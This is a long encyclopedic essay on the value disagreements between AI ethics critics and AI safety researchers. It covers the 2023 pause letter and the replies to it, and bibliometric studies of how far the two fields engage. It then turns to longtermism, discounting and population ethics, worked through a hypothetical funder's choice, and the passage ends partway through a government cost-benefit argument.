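# Value disagreements between AI ethics critics and AI safety researchers

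## The two groups, and how to tell a value disagreement from a factual one

AI ethics critics and AI safety researchers are two loose groups who study the harms of artificial intelligence and disagree about which should come first. The critics are concerned first with discrimination, exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power, and they object to the attention that human extinction gets. The safety researchers focus first on preventing catastrophe, including the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates both fields to the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems.

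The two groups disagree about facts, such as how capable AI systems are and how likely they are to escape control. They also disagree about values, such as whose harm matters most, how much a merely possible harm should count, and who should decide. People on both sides tend to mix the two kinds of disagreement, often within a single paragraph, as in an exchange from 2023.

### The letters of 2023

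In March 2023, thousands of people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they refused. Their reasons ranged from machine-made propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The request was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

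The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models. The four replied on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They endorsed a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but rejected most of the rest. They argued that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

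Some of what they wrote is a claim of fact. They held that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflates what automated systems can do and tricks people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. Evidence bears on both points. Other parts are claims of value. They argued that gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and immigrants who face "digital border walls" should have a say in what gets built, and that companies should answer for what their products put out. No benchmark result could refute either demand. Some sentences make both kinds of claim. They called longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. This describes what longtermists attend to and judges that longtermists ought to attend to something else.

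Mitchell's comments in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also mix factual and value disagreements. She complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which is a point about measurement. She also said that ignoring "active harms" is a privilege not everybody has. This second objection would still apply even if there were a clear way to compare models' power.

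The factual dispute also continues. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. A reader who accepts this will have trouble stating a forecast about when "AI" might escape control, let alone agreeing with one.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter document, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of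 extinction'* (2023), the statement was brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion.

The sentence is so brief that it leaves much of what the signatories believe unclear. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. It does not rank extinction above present harms, and the press release adds that people must address those too. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in three and someone who thinks it is one in a thousand could both sign, as could people with quite different reasons for caring.

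### Tendencies with a good deal of variety inside them

Neither group has a formal membership. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes two stereotypes and argues against them. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. People also disagree about whether companies should release their models openly and whether AI firms hold undemocratic power, in ways that the two labels do not predict. Many people belong to neither group, including security specialists, open-source developers and those who want AI to advance faster.

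The usual vocabulary is also misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, because both will be around for the foreseeable future. Using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people the police stop. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) wants to drop "long-term" as well, since many of the experts who worry about a loss of control expect the decisive advances within years. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference between the fields mainly one of emphasis.

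Once the stereotypes are set aside, Bristow and colleagues find four differences between the fields. The fields come from different academic cultures, and they disagree about how far developers can steer the effects of what they build. They also make different forecasts. Safety researchers generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is impossible, or negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Finally, they differ in values, "independently of the probability" that anyone assigns to catastrophe. The safety agenda is mainly utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens. This account is based on a reading of the two research agendas, not a survey of researchers, so it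 is better to treat it as a hypothesis about what people value than as a measurement.

Emily Bender objects to the idea that there was ever one community to divide. She gave a post of July 2023 the title "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a break within a body that was once whole, and on that point the history mostly supports her. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophical work on existential risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. (They go on to call the result a schism anyway.)

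Bristow and colleagues cite Bender's post for two claims. The first is that safety concerns have their roots in eugenics, a charge that other critics have developed under the acronym TESCREAL. The second is that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. Someone who thinks this will see little to gain from mediation between two reasonable sides. Bristow and colleagues believe that those who reject bridge-building are a minority.

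### How far the two literatures engage with each other

Two studies have taken a quantitative approach. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output since 2018 of the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety research has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and the publications and preprints of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

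A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One score was for engagement, or how directly the paper takes up the other field's positions. The other was for integration, or how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. The authors treated anything under 3 as low, which yields four modes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
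| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Confrontation was rare on both sides, but more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (6 papers, or 0.34%). Häggström found a difference in the same direction when he surveyed the public quarrel, where calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

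Most of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't distinguish refusal from a lack of relevance. A paper on how image classifiers handle noise has no particular reason to discuss racial disparity, yet it is counted in the same category as a paper whose author is avoiding the dispute. The confrontation category has a similar problem, since it includes any paper that engages closely with the other field without merging the two frameworks, even if its criticism is polite.

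The machine classification has its own limits. The authors checked 272 papers by hand, comprising all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 drawn at random from those it had classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own verdict if the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check. The random sample is also too small. Even if all 100 papers had been classified correctly, an error rate of 3% among the disengaged papers would remain possible. That would be about 100 misclassified papers, compared with a total of 163 in the rare modes.

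The dataset also leaves out social media and the forums where much of the safety debate takes place, such as LessWrong, as its authors acknowledge. Neither the pause letter nor the reply to it would have counted. This gap matters more for the study of values, because the low rate of confrontation describes how researchers write for conferences and laboratories, and they may be much blunter elsewhere.

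Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that matched safety or ethics keywords and then passed a language model's relevance check. They linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The connections between camps depended on a small number of papers and researchers: 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these connections, and when they removed the 200 best-connected researchers, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 89.7%.

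In the co-authorship study's own table, 51.0% of the 4,564 authors in the network had work that matched both keyword lists, more than the pure safety and pure ethics authors combined. This doesn't fit well with the idea of two sealed communities, though keywords are a crude marker of allegiance, so the overlap may not mean much. Both studies found little substantive contact between the groups, but people in most sciences also write with colleagues who share their methods. Neither study can show whether the reason is a difference in values, forecasts or training, because a co-authorship link or an engagement score would look the same in each case.

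### Belief, attitude and crux

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh end by asking for a shared vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from value conflicts. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson supplied a good part of one in *Ethics and Language* (1944). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when two historians give different dates for a voyage. They disagree in attitude when they want things that cannot both happen. In one of Stevenson's examples, two friends are choosing where to dine, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other wants quiet. They may agree on every fact about the restaurants and still disagree about where to eat.

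Moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and Stevenson thought the important question was how the two connect. If one friend dislikes the restaurant with music only because he thinks it is expensive, checking the menu may settle the dispute, but it won't if he simply dislikes music. Stevenson concluded that evidence can settle a moral disagreement only to the extent that the disagreement in attitude depends on a disagreement in belief. He also thought that moral judgements mainly express attitudes. Many philosophers deny this, but they can still accept the distinction. Someone who thinks moral principles are true or false can still see that people may agree on the probability of an AI takeover and disagree about how much a takeover matters compared with a wrongful arrest.

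A crux is a belief or value that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. It is empirical if it is a claim of fact or a forecast, and normative if it is a value or moral principle. A normative crux can therefore remain when people agree on the facts. Häggström treats the core issue as empirical. On his view, efforts to silence talk of existential risk from AI are misguided if the risk is real, but there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere if it is imaginary. The value difference that Bristow and colleagues describe would be a second crux only if it changes what someone would do.

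To test whether a value disagreement affects a recommendation, both sides can accept the same facts for the sake of argument, then change one value and hold everything else fixed. If the recommendation changes, that value is a normative crux, at least given those facts. If it doesn't, the disagreement may be sincere and deep, but it makes no difference to this decision. Holding the values fixed and changing one fact identifies the empirical cruxes.

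### The funder's choice

Applying the test requires a decision, and an invented one is useful because nobody can dispute its facts. Suppose a funder with $100 million must choose between two proposals. One would stop a benefits-fraud algorithm that will otherwise wrongly accuse 30,000 families. The other would reduce by 1 in 100,000 the chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to calculate how much $100 million would really change the probability of extinction. The example also simply assumes that the funder can't do both.

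The usual tool for such comparisons is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option with n possible outcomes,

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p is the probability of an outcome and v is its value. With 8 billion people alive, and a chance r of catastrophe if the funder does nothing, the expected number of deaths is r × 8 billion. The AI project changes r to r − 0.00001. The difference is 0.00001 × 8 billion, or 80,000 expected deaths averted, and r drops out of the sum. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20% and an optimist who puts it at 0.1% can therefore accept the same figure. Someone who puts the risk below 1 in 100,000 cannot, because no project can remove more risk than there is. Many AI ethics critics would say exactly this, and that is why the example has to stipulate the number.

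The money for the AI project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether everyone dies. The expected number of deaths prevented is therefore 80,000, at $1,250 each, but this is an average, and no possible outcome has 80,000 people rescued. The families, at about $3,333 each, are certain to be helped.

To compare the options, the funder needs to decide how much weight to give the harm to one family relative to one death. The table shows which option has the higher expected value under three different weights and three sizes of effect for the AI project.

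| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths averted | Family counts as 0.1 deaths (total 3,000) | Family counts as 1 death (total 30,000) | Family counts as 3 deaths (total 90,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | AI project | AI project | Families |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | AI project | Families | Families |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Families | Families | Families |

Suppose one funder thinks a wrongful accusation is a tenth as bad as a death, and another thinks it is just as bad. On the stipulated facts in the top row, both still fund the AI project despite this large moral disagreement. They would switch only if they counted a wrongly accused family as worse than about 2.7 deaths, which is higher than most people would go, even allowing that a family is several people. In the middle row, the disagreement determines which project each one funds. In the bottom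 row, it again makes no difference, and both protect the families. Whether a value is a crux therefore depends on the facts, and a claim that two people "really" disagree about values is incomplete until someone states the factual assumptions.

Some values act as rules rather than weights. A third funder might hold that anyone who can stop a known injustice must do so, regardless of any calculation about remote chances. She picks the families in every cell. Her principle is a normative crux between her and a funder who follows expected value, even in the top left cell, where the AI project has its largest lead. A better estimate of the probability would not resolve their disagreement.

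The figure of 80,000 also leaves out everyone whose birth an extinction would prevent, because it counts only the 8 billion people alive now. Whether to count those future people is a question of value, and a funder who does could get a figure many times larger.

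## How much people who do not yet exist should count

If humanity lasts another million years, with ten billion people born each century, 100 trillion people are still to come. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would then save, in expectation, a billion future people as well as 80,000 people alive today. To choose the families instead, the funder would have to think one wrongful accusation is worse than 33,000 deaths, and hardly anyone thinks that. Someone who accepts the stipulated facts and still wants to protect the families needs either a rule that overrides this calculation or a reason to give future people less weight than the living.

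### The argument for strong longtermism

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it then loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the largest total of well-being should still put safety ahead of fast technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of a billion-year future, and reducing the risk of never settling the supercluster by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding that delay.

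Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, tried to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Strong longtermism, as they define it, is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They don't deny that people can do a lot of good in the next century. They think the best available far-future benefits are many times larger. In its simplest form the argument has four premises:

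1. A person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some things that people can do now would foreseeably improve the far future.
4. Extra good lives make the world better, and an uncertain benefit is worth its size multiplied by its probability.

The first of the four claims, and the plainest moral one, is that the importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens", as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*.

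On numbers, the 100 trillion people in the funder's sum are Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. It treats humanity as a typical mammal species that never leaves Earth. Settling the solar system would allow about 10²⁷ lives, and settling the Milky Way with digital minds about 10⁴⁵. Nobody has to think these futures likely for them to dominate the average. A 1 in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, is far lower than that. (Whether anyone should trust sums driven by small chances of vast outcomes is a dispute of its own.)

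The third premise needs more defence, since nobody can predict what most present actions will lead to in a thousand years, and their foreseeable effects may all fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the world can enter some conditions and stay in them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. They think rule by an artificial superintelligence, or by a dictator who controls one, might last as long as civilisation does.

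They then compare spending on AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, the same reduction the funder estimated for a tenth of the money. Each $100 then gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the whole future. If 100 trillion people are still to come, that chance is worth 100 lives in expectation, or 4,000 times as many as $100 of bednets would save.

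Greaves and MacAskill's other examples, further asteroid detection and better pandemic defences, are more cost-effective than bednets on the two larger estimates of future population, but not on the smallest, 100 trillion people. If the smallest estimate is right, their conclusion depends on the AI example, and they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their cost-effectiveness figures there.

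### Discounting for time

One way to give future people less weight is to discount future deaths at an annual rate r, so that a death t years from now counts 1/(1 + r)ᵗ as much as a death today. At 1%, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, because 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145. At 2%, it counts as much as about 20,000.

For the funder, a 1% annual discount rate removes nearly all of the future's weight. At that rate, all future years together count as much as 100 undiscounted years, so a hundred million births a year, continuing indefinitely, count the same as ten billion births now. The billion expected future lives become 100,000, and nearly two-thirds of those are in the coming century. Greaves and MacAskill agree that a zero rate is "near-essential" and that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument.

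The discount rate is hard to justify. Derek Parfit gave the standard objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later a child steps on it. The wound is just as bad as it would have been the next day, and the fact that the child had not yet been born is no excuse for leaving the glass. The usual reasons for discounting include that later effects are less certain and that later people will be richer. Parfit argued that where these are good reasons, people should adjust for the uncertainty or the wealth directly, because the date is a poor measure of either and some later people will be poorer.

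Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, also imagines that the whole universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years and nobody notices. Buying a present today for a partner's birthday "tomorrow" would make as much sense as ever, although the partner would not open it for a millennium. Discounting also looks odd when applied from the past to the present. At a rate of 2% a year, a ruler in 1526 should have accepted almost 20,000 deaths in 2026 to prevent one death in his own time.

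Nearly all philosophers reject a pure preference for earlier benefits. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of specialists in discounting rejected this preference, so someone could still defend it. But Parfit's objection is strong, and anyone who uses discounting to resist longtermism must also give less weight to the long-run damage from climate change and nuclear waste.

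### Special ties to people alive now

A parent may save her own child before two strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. Similarly, someone could think that living people owe more to one another than to remote descendants, even if everyone's life matters equally. Kinship is one possible reason. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that a generation may be more closely related to its near successors than to distant ones. Gratitude and compensation are other possible reasons. A company that built its product on artists' work may owe those artists a debt that it does not owe to people born in the year 3000.

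Riedener doubts that such ties can outweigh the claims of very many future people. They give reasons to favour relatives, benefactors and people one has harmed over strangers, but they don't lower anybody's claim below a stranger's, which is already considerable. A chance to help a quadrillion strangers would therefore still take precedence over almost everything else. In the funder's case, counting each contemporary as a hundred future people reduces the billion expected lives to the equivalent of ten million, which still far outweighs the families' claims.

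Riedener offers two other reasons for caring less about people in the very distant future. Their friendships, art and virtues may be so unlike ours that nobody today can genuinely appreciate what makes their lives good, and it would be inauthentic to act as if we could. Helping them remotely and indirectly also gives less meaning to the helper's own life than helping people whose lives she can understand. Both reasons depend on contested claims about well-being, and the argument from authenticity looks weak when the question is whether distant people will starve, because everyone understands why starving is bad. Riedener thinks present societies should probably do much more for the far future, while still often helping contemporaries even when the expected good is smaller.

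A special tie can also be a debt. An employer who owes wages must pay them before giving the money to charity, however effective the charity is. Such a debt gives particular living people priority without implying that future people count for less, but it binds only whoever owes it.

### Making people happy and making happy people

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which Roberts (2025) quotes with slight corrections in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, is that we are "in favour of making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". A couple who decide not to have a child have not made that child worse off, however happy the child would have been, because there is no such child.

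People who hold this view reject the first half of premise 4, that extra good lives make the world better. They can still give equal weight to present people and to future people who will exist regardless. If a toxic dump will poison a village in 2200, they can hold that the villagers' illness matters as much as illness now. But on their view, preventing the village from ever existing would not make the world worse just because it would have contained good lives.

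Part of the appeal of the view is that its main rival, the total view, has an ugly consequence. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of a trillion, so the total view implies that the second world is better. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

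Neutrality about happy lives also fits half of what most people believe about having children. A couple don't seem to have a duty to conceive just because their child would be happy, but they do seem to have a strong reason not to conceive if they know the child would live briefly and in constant agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. It's hard to explain because neither child exists yet, so if possible misery counts against creating someone, possible happiness ought to count in favour.

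Johann Frick's explanation is that reasons to give people good lives apply only if those people exist. Promises work similarly. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has to make promises just to have more to keep. Creating a miserable person is like making a promise that one is certain to break.

The asymmetry has an alarming implication for the whole future. Suppose that 1% of the 100 trillion people to come would have lives worse than no life at all. If misery counts and happiness doesn't, painless extinction would seem better than survival, because it would end the lives of the eight billion people alive now but prevent a trillion terrible ones. A defender can reply that happy lives may offset miserable ones, even though they don't by themselves give us a reason to create anybody. That reply avoids the conclusion, but it gives happiness some role in judging whether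 the future should exist, which is close to what the slogan was meant to deny.

### Depletion and the non-identity problem

Parfit's most influential case raises a difficulty for the person-affecting view that does not depend on population size. In this case, a community must choose between depleting its natural resources and conserving them. Depletion would make life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. Depletion seems plainly wrong.

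But the choice also affects who is born. Different policies lead people to take different jobs, live in different towns, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After a few generations, nobody alive under Depletion would have existed under Conservation. The non-identity problem is that, as long as their lives are worth living, none of them can say that Depletion made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have been born.

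For example, Conservation might lead to ten billion people in 2400 at a well-being level of 80, and Depletion to ten billion different people at 50. On a strict person-affecting view, no one in 2400 has a complaint, so nothing that happens to them counts against Depletion. Bostrom noted the same consequence in 2003, writing that almost no distant person's well-being depends on what anyone does now, because another choice would have led to different people.

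Parfit's answer was that, when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This doesn't require that any particular person be harmed. Others keep more of the original idea with a "wide" version, which matches each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other and compares each pair. On a wide view, Depletion is worse by 30 points for each of the ten billion pairs. Greaves and MacAskill think a "narrow" version is implausible because it implies that the two populations can't be compared. I doubt many environmentalists would disagree.

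### What is wrong with extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he guessed that most people would think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars, and he thought they were wrong. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. Anyone who counts only those deaths should agree with most people. But if the survivors of the first war would have rebuilt, the second also prevents the 100 trillion lives to come, and on the total view that loss is over 12,000 times larger than the deaths of everyone now alive.

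The funder's choice depends heavily on how much people who do not yet exist should count. The table assumes 100 trillion future people and a cut of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of extinction. Before any discount, every row except the last counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death.

| Treatment of future people | Expected lives credited to the AI project | Deaths that one wrongful accusation must outweigh for the families to win |
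|---|---|---|
| Full weight | About 1 billion | About 33,000 |
| Each contemporary counts as 100 future people | About 10 million | About 340 |
| Discount of 1% a year | 180,000 | 6 |
| Discount of 2% a year | 130,000 | 4.3 |
| No weight for lives that extinction would prevent | 80,000 | 2.7 |

A funder who considers an accusation as bad as one death picks the AI project in every row. If the project cut the risk by only 1 in a million, every figure would be a tenth as large, and the same funder would pick the AI project in the first two rows but the families in the other three. The choice would then depend on how much the funder counts future people, which would make that question a normative crux.

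Extinction can be wrong for reasons besides the lives it prevents. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, someone who thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The first two don't count because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and civilisation isn't a person. On this account, an AI system that killed everyone would still commit an enormous wrong against the eight billion people it killed. But if everyone freely and contentedly stopped having children, they would seem to wrong no one.

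Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people, and argue that such people may have a claim to exist. If they do, their numbers matter again. But a claim normally belongs to somebody, and after extinction there would be nobody whose claim had been ignored.

Samuel Scheffler argues that the prospect of human extinction would make the lives of people who already exist worse. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines someone who will live out a normal lifespan but knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after she dies. Much of what she does might then seem pointless to her, such as doing cancer research that will take decades, writing a novel or keeping up a tradition, because she does these things on the assumption that others will come later. Scheffler also considers a world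 in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early, and he expects widespread despair there. He concludes that people depend on the survival of humanity for much of the value in their own lives, perhaps more than they depend on their own survival.

Scheffler's argument gives a fairly deep person-affecting reason to care about extinction, but that reason doesn't grow with the number of future people. A novelist who needs readers after her death gains no more from 10²⁴ of them than from ten billion. The despair he describes also requires that people know extinction is coming. A sudden AI catastrophe would defeat their projects without giving them time to despair, so only part of his reason would apply.

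### Concern for future people among the critics

The evidence on how much AI ethics critics think future people should count is mostly indirect. The DAIR statement accuses longtermists of ignoring actual harms, but that complaint is compatible with almost any view about how much a future person counts. "Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and their coauthors, is more revealing. It asks whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English language models. This concern includes people who live there now, but many of the people who could lose their homes by 2100 have not been born. Someone who thought unborn people didn't count would have little reason to mention the date.

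The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), who criticises longtermism from the left, assumes that people should care about those who come later. But she calls longtermism a poor guide to "solicitude for prospective humans" and thinks longtermists divert attention from current misery.

So both sides of the dispute can care about the future. Asking about two policies can show where they differ. One would spare the ten billion people of 2150 from famine. The other would raise their number to eleven billion, with everyone equally well off. A critic who supports the first and is indifferent to the second gives future people full weight but sees no duty to create more of them. She can defend the Maldives and still credit the AI project with only 80,000 expected lives.

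Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, defends something like this position. He says that most people worried about climate change would accept that future people count, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives better. He disagrees with MacAskill about population ethics. He argues that if extra happy lives don't in themselves make the world better, small risks of extinction no longer outweigh all other concerns, and what matters is improving the lives of those who will exist.

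Steele (2022) replies in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that neutrality has disturbing consequences too. Her argument draws on the philosophers John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz and uses only four small worlds. The numbers are levels of well-being, and a dash means the person never exists.

| World | Ana | Ben | Extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
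| D | 3 | 3 | – |

Neutrality implies that B is no worse than A, since the only difference is an extra person with a life worth living. C is better than B, because it has a larger total (9 against 8) and is more equal. So C can't be worse than A, because then A would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. Yet Ben has one point less in C than in A, and Ana gains nothing. Adding a person was supposed to be neutral, but here it offsets Ben's loss.

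Neutrality can also cancel out a gain. C is no better than D, by neutrality, and C is better than B, so B can't be better than D, even though Ben is better off in B and nobody is worse off. This is why Broome calls neutrality "greedy".

The result is awkward for anyone who accepts neutrality and worries about the climate. Global warming will probably change how many people are born, perhaps by a lot. Broome argued that if this change is neutral, it will cancel out the harm of warming, and we would have to conclude that warming is "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele adds that peace may be no better than extinction, though Setiya's objection to Parfit's ranking assumed it was clearly better. Peace would be a huge gain for those now alive, but it also brings countless extra people, and their neutral lives can cancel out that gain.

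A defender of neutrality can restrict it, as Roberts does, to cases where no other available outcome would be better for the added person. In Steele's example, the extra person could have had 3 in C instead of 1 in B, so adding her at 1 is not neutral under this restriction, and the first step of the argument fails. The drawback is that whether B is worse than A can depend on whether C is available. Steele allows that some versions of neutrality are less greedy than others and that one of them may be defensible.

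There is also a middle position between neutrality and total utilitarianism. *puzzles for everyone*, a reply to Setiya on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for presenting a false choice between the two and for mentioning the drawbacks of only one.

The complaint in *puzzles for everyone* is fair but limited. Somebody might think adding a happy life matters a hundredth as much as saving an existing one. The funder would then credit the AI project with about ten million expected lives, which is still far more than the families could match.

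Philosophers still disagree about longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics of the view, among them Steele and Mogensen. In the abstract of a 2022 talk (Institute for Futures Studies, 2022), Steele advised people who want to resist longtermist demands to challenge the factual assumptions behind them, because the demands are hard to avoid by rejecting the moral principles.

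Even a firm believer in neutrality has reason to care about one danger Greaves and MacAskill describe, which is that a dictator could use advanced AI to make his rule permanent. A large population would then live under that rule for a very long time. Preventing this would improve the lives of whoever exists, however many people there are, so it matters on wide person-affecting views as well as on the total view. The same may be true of preventing an AI takeover that leaves a large population behind, although that population might consist mainly of digital minds, and people disagree about whether such minds would have moral standing. AI ethics critics who fear that a few firms or governments will use AI to entrench their power are already worried about people who will be alive in 2200, and that worry doesn't require a view on whether more people should exist.

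## Whether preventing an AI catastrophe can be justified by living people alone

A funder who gives no weight to people who don't yet exist, and who considers a wrongful accusation as bad as a death, would still choose the AI project if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If it cut the chance by only 1 in a billion, it would avert 8 expected deaths, and helping the families would do far more good by this funder's standards. The table compares this funder with one who also gives full weight to 100 trillion future people.

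| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved, living people only | Choice | Expected lives saved, with future people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | AI project | 1 billion | AI project |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Families | 100 million | AI project |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Families | 100,000 | AI project |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Families | 10,000 | Families |

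The first funder switches to the families when the cut falls below about 1 in 270,000, and the second when it falls below about 1 in 3.3 billion. The weight given to future people is a normative crux only between those two points, because outside them both funders make the same choice.

The result also depends on what else the money could buy. For a donor who cares equally about everyone alive, and about nobody else, the choice between AI safety and bednets turns on an empirical question: how much each costs per death averted. Greaves and MacAskill's figures assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, of which $1 billion of AI safety spending would remove a hundredth. That works out to $12,500 for each expected death averted among the living, about three times the price of saving a life with bednets, so this donor should buy bednets. If the chance is 10% and the money still removes a hundredth of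 it, the cost falls to $125 per death, far less than with bednets, and the donor should fund AI safety.

### The cost-benefit case for governments

Rich governments routinely pay far more than $4,000 to save one of their own citizens, so the case from living people is easier to make to them than to a global charity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and their calculation has four steps:

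1. **Risk.** They take estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. **Cost and effect.** They propose a package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
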